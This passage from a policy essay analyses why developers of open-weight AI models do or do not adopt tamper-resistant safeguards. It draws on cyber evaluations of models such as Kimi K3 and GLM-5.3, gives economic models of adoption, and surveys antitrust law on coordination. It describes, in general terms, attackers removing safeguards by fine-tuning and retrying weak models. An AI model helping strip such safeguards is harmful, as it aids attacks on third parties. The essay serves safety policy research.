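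AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3 partly answers this. It measured how far each model got towards a working exploit for 41 vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 was the best open model but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin. In August, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights' licence was permissive.

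### What happens at the threshold

Hardening the leading model blocks only the attacks that are beyond the best unprotected model, so its value does not fall steadily as the unprotected model improves. Suppose three attacks require capability levels of 30, 60 and 90, the hardened leader is at 95, and the best unprotected model is at 70. Hardening the leader then blocks only the third attack. If the unprotected model improves to 85, the leader's advantage falls from 25 points to 10, but hardening still blocks the third attack. Once the unprotected model reaches 90, hardening the leader blocks none of the three. People can therefore infer little about safety from a shrinking gap between models unless they also know which capability levels dangerous attacks require.

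Real thresholds are less sharp because a weaker model may succeed occasionally. If a model gets each step of an attack right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a five-step attack 77% of the time and a 32-step attack 19% of the time. For a model that gets 90% right, the figures are 59% and 3%. The two models are close substitutes in the short attack, but the better one is about six times as likely to finish the long one. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 did so well on separate tasks but stalled in longer attacks. Irregular found it less reliable than the closed models it resembled.

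An attacker can make up for low reliability by trying again. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 38 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2, so V4-Pro would be equally good value even if it succeeded 38 times less often. Retrying works only if V4-Pro can succeed at all, and there is some reason to doubt that it can, because it fell well short in AISI's test.

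Repeated attempts also carry a risk of discovery. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level security puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many tries when privately searching public code for flaws, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. If each try carried a 1% chance of detection, the chance of getting through 367 tries unnoticed would be less than 3%. A weaker model may therefore replace a hardened one for finding a vulnerability, but not for exploiting it against a company that is watching its network.

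### Measuring whether one model can replace another

To find out whether an unprotected model can replace a hardened one in a given domain, evaluators would need to:

1. Choose a specific attack and attacker, and decide in advance how large a difference in success would matter.
2. Remove the safeguards from the unprotected model and fine-tune it for the task, with the budget and tools that the attacker would have.
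3. Run it on unseen tasks alongside the hardened developer's own version of its model without safeguards, which represents the capability that hardening withholds.
4. Check the results against what people achieve with each model, and with neither.

OpenAI's tests show why the second step is needed. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's estimate for human experts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides tools for measuring dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards. In their tests on the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the difference between the two measurements grew with model size, so comparing models as released can be most misleading for the largest ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open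 models it tested, and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how large a difference matters, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent. Suppose two models each solve half of 70 tasks, with one attempt per task. If the tasks are treated as independent samples from a wider field, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the models is about 17 points either way, so one model could be substantially better without the test revealing it. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks and several attempts at each, as AISI did, reduces the number of tasks needed, but a verdict of "comparable" from a few dozen tasks is still very uncertain.

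The last and hardest step is finding the threshold itself. All the models in OpenAI's biology comparison beat the average human score on a virology troubleshooting test but fell below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Evaluators can't determine from these results whether a novice with the model could complete a dangerous procedure. A controlled trial could provide better evidence by giving one group the stronger model without its safeguards, another the unprotected model, and a third only the internet, then having all three attempt a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. If the first two groups did equally well, within a margin chosen beforehand, hardening the stronger model would add little protection against novices attempting that kind of work. Experts might still benefit from the stronger model, so they would need a separate trial.

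## What a developer loses by adopting costly safeguards alone

Customers can switch between comparable models as easily as attackers can. If safeguards weaken a model, delay its release or make it harder to adapt, some customers will choose a rival's model. How many leave depends mostly on whether the safeguard blocks a skill that customers pay for.

### What the safeguards cost

Filtering training data is cheap when it works. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computing for it and found no measurable loss of general ability. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) cites estimates that DeepSeek's base model cost about $5.6 million to train, not counting earlier research, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model about $170 million. If filtering took 1% of those sums, it would cost about $56,000 and $1.7 million, respectively.

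A filter that fails can cost much more than the filtering itself. A one-in-twenty chance of having to repeat the $170 million run would have an expected cost of $8.5 million, five times the cost of filtering. Casper and colleagues list reasons filters might fail more often in large models. Internet text comes in many languages, and nobody knows whether bigger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. Removing one subject may also weaken a model in another.

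Defences added after the main training reduce a model's abilities more. Casper and colleagues find that methods which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to badly damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did. Far smaller losses would matter commercially, because in June 2026 only about five points separated the best open model from the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge.

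Testing adds to the developer's costs. An attacker can vary the training data, the algorithm, the number of steps and the size of each step, and Casper and colleagues consider it too expensive to try every combination. The nine attacks in *TAMPERBENCH*, with 40 configurations each, already require 360 runs per model. Most of the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

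Delaying a release hurts a developer more when its model's lead is short. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is 8% of a six-month lead but a third of a six-week one. Leads can be even shorter than six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index within days of K3's release.

The loss of adaptability is harder to quantify. Taboga compares open-weight models to open-source software, which appealed most to organisations that wanted to inspect it, change it and run it on their own machines. A safeguard that resisted all fine-tuning would remove much of the reason to download a model. A filter that removed only dangerous virology would not affect a bank training the model on its own documents, but it might make the model less useful to a vaccine company.

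### Why cyber safeguards cost more than biological ones

Few customers need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous, but many want one that can program. To exploit a security flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, write a program that triggers the flaw, run it, and try again when it fails. A programmer fixing a bug does nearly the same work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

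Moonshot promoted K3 as a coding model that could "sustain long engineering sessions" and use other software tools, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Those abilities also help in a long attack. In the simulated company network described earlier, which had no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

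These results don't show whether Moonshot trained K3 to hack. But Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, and advertised the result. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. Z.AI also says its models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, and it offers to scan open-source projects for more. A developer who removed this skill would risk making its model worse at programming and would lose the customers who want help with defence.

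### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues surveyed sixteen models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. They used Hugging Face's download figures from 15 October 2025 to identify the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They took each organisation's most downloaded model, treating models that shared documentation as one family. The ten were Qwen3 (Alibaba), DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Granite 3.3 (IBM), Phi-4 (Microsoft), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 (Z.AI). The survey also included six image and video models, chosen because earlier studies had named them as common tools for making deepfakes.

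They searched each model's technical report or model card for five kinds of safeguard. For each kind, they recorded whether the developer had written nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper.

| Safeguard | Language models with any mention (of 10) | Image and video models with any mention (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unsafe training data | 6 | 2 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | 0 |
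| Tests of tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Release in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing models after release | 0 | 0 |

Of the 80 combinations of model and safeguard, 71 had no mention. Casper and colleagues did not judge how well any method worked. The sample covers popular models rather than the most capable ones, and it predates K3 and GLM-5.2.

Developers may not be using tamper-resistance safeguards, may be using them without documenting them, or may lack methods that work. The first and last possibilities may be closely connected, because a developer has little reason to use tamper-resistant training if the available methods badly damage the model.

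### The market after Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched ranking for coding web interfaces (The Wire China, 2026). Running the full set of Artificial Analysis tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. Taboga concludes that K3 gave buyers another credible supplier at existing prices, whereas DeepSeek's R1 had offered similar abilities at a much lower price in January 2025.

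K3's closest competitors lost the most in Taboga's comparison. From 15 to 17 July, shares in Z.AI, also called Zhipu AI, dropped 35% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, dropped 17%, while the Nasdaq 100 fell 3%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%. Taboga does not claim that K3 caused these movements, because companies were also reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated. He interprets the pattern as a sign that a company is more exposed when it has little to sell besides its models.

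If he is right, the companies that publish the strongest open weights are among those least able to accept a weaker model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, notes that OpenAI and Google publish open models but keep their most capable systems on services they control. They could lose some open-weight users without much damage to their main business. Moonshot and Z.AI depend more on how their best models compare with rivals. Under the weakest-link rule, the developers that lose the most from safeguards relative to what they gain determine how much protection everyone gets.

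Customers have also shown that they will switch models. On OpenRouter, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 62% of the tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. Use of those models nearly tripled in that time, but the rest of the market grew much faster. Taboga also mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

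Moonshot had another reason to want K3 to be easy to adapt. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had too little computing capacity. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the company published the weights on 27 July, along with tools for running them efficiently. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, explains that other companies can then run the model on their own computers, so it spreads further than Moonshot's hardware would allow. A safeguard that made K3 harder to host or customise would weaken that strategy.

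The American reaction gave developers little reason to accept such a loss. David Sacks blamed data-centre restrictions, state regulation and proposals to approve models before release, and wrote: "This is how you lose the AI race." Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Neither response would have favoured a hardened model over an unprotected one. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models did not yet cover open models.

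### The adoption condition with lost customers

In the earlier example, each of ten developers gained b = 10 if all of them hardened their models and paid c = 2 to harden its own. That cost was the same whatever the others did. Suppose that a hardened developer also loses d = 4 in business whenever at least one rival stays unprotected. If each rival adopts with probability q, all nine do so with probability q⁹, and adopting pays when

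q⁹ × b − c − (1 − q⁹) × d > 0

Collecting the terms that contain q⁹ gives

q⁹ × (b + d) > c + d

With these numbers, the chance that all nine rivals adopt, q⁹, has to exceed 6/14, or about 43%, so q has to exceed about 0.91. Without the lost business, q⁹ only had to exceed 2/10, or 20%, so q had to exceed about 0.84.

| Number of developers | Confidence needed in each rival, d = 0 | Confidence needed in each rival, d = 4 |
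|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 43% |
| 5 | 67% | 81% |
| 10 | 84% | 91% |
| 20 | 92% | 96% |

Biology and cyber safeguards differ in c and d. If filtering out virology costs 0.5 and loses another 0.5 in business, a developer with nine rivals needs to be 77% confident that each will do the same. If removing hacking skill costs 2 and loses 10, because programmers go elsewhere, the developer needs to be 94% confident. These figures are invented, but any safeguard that damages a product's main selling point will raise the threshold in the same way.

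The condition assumes that a developer that doesn't adopt safeguards earns nothing, which may make adopting look better than it is. An unprotected developer can win the customers that adopters lose. If nine developers adopt and each loses 4, the tenth could gain up to 36 by staying unprotected, while adopting would be worth 10 − 2 = 8. If it captures more than about 22% of the lost business, it does better by staying unprotected, even if it is certain that all the others will adopt. Developers would need a binding rule, a payment for adopting, or customers who cared more about safeguards.

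### Clauses that respond to a rival's release

Some developers' safety policies already take rivals' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

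Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, and the minimum formula shows why that criticism could matter. Suppose a rival releases a model that attackers can crack for $200, and a second developer then weakens its own comparable model so that cracking it costs $300 instead of $50,000. Attackers can still use the rival's model for $200, so the overall risk barely changes. The second model also remains more protective than the first. Read literally, the conditions would therefore let the developer drop nearly all of its protection against misuse.

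Such clauses might make a developer more willing to adopt safeguards in the first place. A developer who can relax its safeguards after a rival's release loses customers only until it responds, which in the example would bring the confidence it needs back from 91% towards 84%. A rival who expects others to respond within weeks also gains less by leaving safeguards out. But one unprotected release could lead several developers to relax their safeguards, possibly on models with abilities the rival's model lacks. Companies that want their customers back would also decide whether two systems are comparable.

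Because nobody can recall released weights, a clause of this kind would be riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Reasons to adopt safeguards anyway

Some buyers pay for more than a model's performance. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. He thinks buyers were paying for reliability, integration with other software and the convenience of not switching. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies also want documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold liable, none of which come with a downloaded model.

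This is better evidence of demand for accountable suppliers than for tamper resistance. A hospital gains little from knowing that a stranger can't retrain its model to help with weapons. It does gain if the safeguards survive its own fine-tuning. A company hosting a hardened model could guarantee that they will, and would bear some of the liability if they failed. However, the closed models' share of OpenRouter traffic had fallen sharply by July 2026, so many buyers there were evidently willing to do without whatever extra assurance those models offered.

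Reputation may have influenced Z.AI's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages in August, a month after its shares lost a third of their value. The company had published no safety framework for the earlier GLM-5.2. It presented the staged release as a service to defenders, but the delay did not remove the model's hacking capabilities.

The best evidence that developers will act without waiting for their rivals is the survey's finding that six out of ten language models had some safety-related curation of their training data. IBM gave the subject its own section, and OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote about a paragraph. Some of these passages describe later safety training rather than filtering data before the model first learns from it, and only filtering has resisted long tampering. Still, developers have been readier to report the safeguard that requires them to give up less. If filtering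 works as well in models with trillions of parameters as it did in one with 6.9 billion, a developer who removes dangerous virology from the training data will give up very little that its customers want, even if every rival leaves it in.

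## Antitrust limits on agreements among developers

In the example with ten developers and lost customers, each developer would harden its own model only if it was about 91% confident that each rival would do the same. Developers could gain that confidence by agreeing to adopt safeguards and checking that everyone did, but American courts view agreements between competitors with suspicion.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

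Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal "per se", meaning that a court presumes the harm and does not consider the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

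Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides alone to harden its models does not violate it, and in general neither does one that follows a rival's example. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour does not by itself show a conspiracy. Developers may therefore copy each other's safeguards, but promising each other to do so could expose them to liability, and that promise is what would give each of them confidence that the others will adopt safeguards too.

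An agreement to withhold unprotected models looks like a limit on output because customers lose a product that competing developers would otherwise have offered. If all ten developers in the example agree to harden their models, none loses business to an unprotected rival, because customers have no unprotected model to switch to. This protection from competition makes the agreement attractive to developers and would also make a court wary of it.

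Safety is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, the engineers could have argued that their rule improved competition, but not that competition itself was harmful. Developers would likewise have to argue that their agreement improves competition, for example because a common safeguard makes businesses more willing to adopt open models. The strongest reason for hardening models, that it protects strangers from attack, would count for little.

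The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect triple damages. Suppose an agreement is worth $80 million to each developer, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost a developer $100 million in ordinary damages, or $300 million when tripled. Ignoring legal fees, the agreement is worth joining only if the chance of losing is below 80/300, or about 27%. If the law allowed only ordinary damages, that threshold would be 80%.

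### Sharing hardening methods

Developers who exchange filtering techniques or the results of failed training runs don't limit anyone's output. Felstead thinks most cooperation of this kind would survive the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) adds some protection by requiring courts to judge joint research, including testing and the exchange of research information, under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government are also liable only for actual damages.

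The Act applies to people making or carrying out a contract, and it does not cover exchanges of price, cost or sales information that the research does not need. Two developers could safely compare which keywords caught dangerous virology. Their legal position would be weaker if they also shared the release dates of their next models.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the notification process generally doesn't help with fast, informal work between researchers. But developers can publish their methods without any agreement with a competitor, and the survey by Casper and colleagues shows that they rarely do. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of public information about hardening.

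### A voluntary technical standard

A standards body could define how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard should withstand and how to test it, leaving each developer to decide whether to comply. Since 2004, the NCRPA has also required courts to apply the rule of reason to standards bodies that follow open and balanced procedures. The act's limit on damages protects the standards body, but generally not the competing companies whose employees take part.

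*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can abuse the process of setting a standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Its members were due to vote at their annual meeting on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel makers had broken antitrust law and awarded a plastic conduit manufacturer $3.8 million, before the tripling that the law requires. The Supreme Court ruled that the right to lobby governments did not protect the steel makers' conduct in a private association, even though governments routinely adopted its code.

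The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedures prevent bias from members with an interest in stifling rivals. Meeting those conditions is the main difficulty for a tamper-resistance standard, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the expertise to write one but also sell closed models that compete with open ones. If they wrote a test that no open-weight model could pass, they would be in much the same position as the steel makers, whether or not their safety concerns were sincere. The standard would be easier to defend if open-weight developers and independent researchers had votes, and if public results showed that some useful model had passed.

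### A pledge not to release unprotected weights

A pledge can take several legal forms, and Felstead's analysis of pauses in AI development shows how much the form matters. He examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer, and then other developers, stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. For open-weight models, the equivalent of stopping work would be not publishing without safeguards.

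| Form of the scheme | Antitrust exposure, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when one fails | Intermediate, because one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | High, because it may count as a plain limit on output |
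| A law requires it | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written for the legal site Lawfare after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) argues that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally riskier. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for labs that break the agreement are all evidence that an agreement exists and of its terms. He thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. He also thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by tests, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market.

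A pledge to make models tamper-resistant should be easier to defend than a pause, because developers could still release as many models as they like and compete on price and ability. That holds only if developers can meet the requirement at reasonable cost, which may be true of a pledge covering virology. A pledge covering hacking could amount to an agreement not to publish capable coding models.

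AI developers have already been sued over public statements about slowing down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers sued all four companies six days later on behalf of other paying customers, claiming that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a law-firm summary dated 8 November, lists the complaint but no ruling. The plaintiffs will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be hard after *Twombly*. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and if developers signed a pledge, future plaintiffs could use it as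 evidence of an agreement.

### A joint refusal by hosting sites

Hugging Face can generally decide on its own to reject models without tamper-resistant safeguards. The antitrust risk is much greater if it agrees with other hosting sites that none of them will carry such models, because the agreement would shut out developers who never consented to it.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused to approve its heater after biased tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone using it. The Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a per se antitrust violation. A developer could make a similar complaint if its model failed a safety test and then disappeared from every major site. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold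 copies of their designs, and the Court held that the harm from copying did not excuse the refusal. That case might be cited against sites that jointly refused to host models distilled from closed ones.

Later law is somewhat more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court declined to automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member. It reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups with market power or control of something competitors need. A few small sites that refused together might therefore avoid automatic condemnation, but a group that included Hugging Face probably would not. A refusal without Hugging Face would barely hinder an attacker.

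The sites could cooperate more safely by sharing technical fingerprints of altered models used in crimes, with each site deciding separately what to delete. This resembles the sharing of cyber-threat information, which the agencies have said they don't regard as an antitrust problem.

### The missing guidelines

Until recently, companies could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would not normally challenge, such as those between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. A joint research project could also qualify if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it.

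Safety zones of that kind are poorly suited to tamper resistance, because weakest-link protection depends on covering the whole market and antitrust law is most tolerant of agreements that cover little of it. An agreement among developers with 20% of the market leaves attackers free to use models from the other 80%, while one that includes every developer of a comparable model is far outside the zone.

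The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), the agencies considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on a replacement, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

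Just Security lists six organizations and individuals whose submissions urged the agencies to address cooperation on AI security: RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center. Security researchers and free-market advocates, who rarely ask for the same thing, are both on the list.

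Felstead wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour for safety research, or at least a promise to apply the rule of reason. His wider set of proposals differs in how much each would protect:

| Proposal | What it would do | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Explain how the agencies judge safety cooperation | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | Let developers ask the Justice Department about a specific plan | The same lawsuits, and the answer can take months |
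| Exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law | Allow companies to share information about dangerous model risks | Agreements to withhold models |
| Amended NCRPA | Apply the rule of reason to limits on output that reduce a specific risk | Agreements that a court still finds unreasonable |

Of these, only the NCRPA amendment would help much with a pledge not to release unprotected weights. The current Act does not cover agreements that restrict a product's distribution, as such a pledge does. Felstead would let developers restrict output through a transparent, time-limited process that others could review. Weight releases are permanent, so a time-limited exemption would need to be renewed for as long as the capability remained dangerous.

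### A bill and its critics

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, with two members of the House, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. As Just Security describes it, the bill would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to reduce listed risks, including biological and cyber weapons. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for that purpose. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop anything that made the risks worse.

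A promise to hold back weights until they had passed a tampering test might count as a coordinated delay. It is less clear that the bill would cover a permanent ban on unprotected releases, or a refusal by hosting sites to carry other companies' models. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

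That autumn, officials were sceptical of the idea. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. This is consistent with his earlier dissent, because guidelines explain the law and an exemption suspends it. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

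The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but still wanted guidance. One thought a standards body could handle safety concerns under present law. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to any balancing of safety against competition, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and would soon be weighing other social goals too. A third warned that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

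### Fear or pretext

The most direct evidence that legal fear prevents cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese companies. The companies had an obvious commercial interest in cooperating, so a lack of interest can't explain their silence. Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' caution for the lack of cooperation. The article is by people who advised the bill's sponsors and have a stake in the argument, but they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also get in the way.

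Other evidence suggests that not all developers share this fear. In September, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic's Amodei had asked for one days earlier. The two companies may have had different activities in mind, since talking about safety is probably lawful already, while a promise to slow down or withhold models may not be. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat coordinated slowing as a limit on output, and that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection.

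The suspicion of pretext is also stronger for some arrangements than for others. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. These objections have little force against a closed developer that shares its filtering methods, since the recipients end up with better open models, but much more against a standard or boycott that keeps open models off the market, because closed developers would gain the customers. An exemption that covered shared research and left the exclusion of outsiders under ordinary antitrust law would meet most of the critics' concerns, but it would not cover the arrangements that could make adoption universal.

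### European law and companies outside any exemption

An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies are based, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can escape the ban if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

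European law has accepted at least one agreement to stop making a worse product. In 1999 the Commission approved a deal in which washing machine manufacturers gave up their least energy-efficient models. It counted customers' lower electricity bills and the benefits of less pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A pledge to meet a minimum level of tamper resistance would look more like the washing machine deal than the diesel cartel, unless it discouraged developers from exceeding the minimum.

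The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. People who bought an efficient washing machine saved money on electricity, but people who download a hardened model get little from it, because most of the benefit goes to potential victims of an attack. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count benefits to society only if the customers who bear the cost largely overlap with, or are part of, the group that benefits. Everyone is a potential victim of a pandemic, so developers could make that case for biological safeguards, but they would have to estimate benefits that are much harder to measure than savings on electricity.

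An exemption also only permits companies to cooperate. Suppose six of the ten developers in the earlier example are American, and an exemption allows them to sign a pledge that all six keep. If each of the other four adopts tamper resistance with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance of universal adoption rises from 35% to 66%. If each adopts it with probability 0.5, the chance is only about 6%.

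## Chinese rules and the incentives of Chinese developers

The four developers outside the American pledge in that example could easily all be Chinese, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. If each developer decides independently and has a 50% chance of adopting tamper resistance, the chance that all four adopt it is about 6%. If the Chinese government makes one decision for all four, with the same odds, that chance is 50%. But the government's existing rules mostly serve purposes other than keeping a model's safeguards in place after someone downloads it.

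### What the content rules reward

Seven Chinese government bodies, led by the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, effective that August. *監管概覽* ("Regulatory Overview"), part of a draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, HKEXnews, summarises them. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under rules in force since March 2022, the provider must file within ten working days of launch and include its own assessment of the algorithm.

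A security standard followed, first as TC260-003 and then as the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It sorts harmful content into risk categories. Providers test their services with question banks and measure how often the services refuse questions they should refuse.

These rules apply to services offered to the Chinese public. A person who downloads the weights only for their own use provides no service. A company in China that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model becomes a provider and has to make its own chatbot pass.

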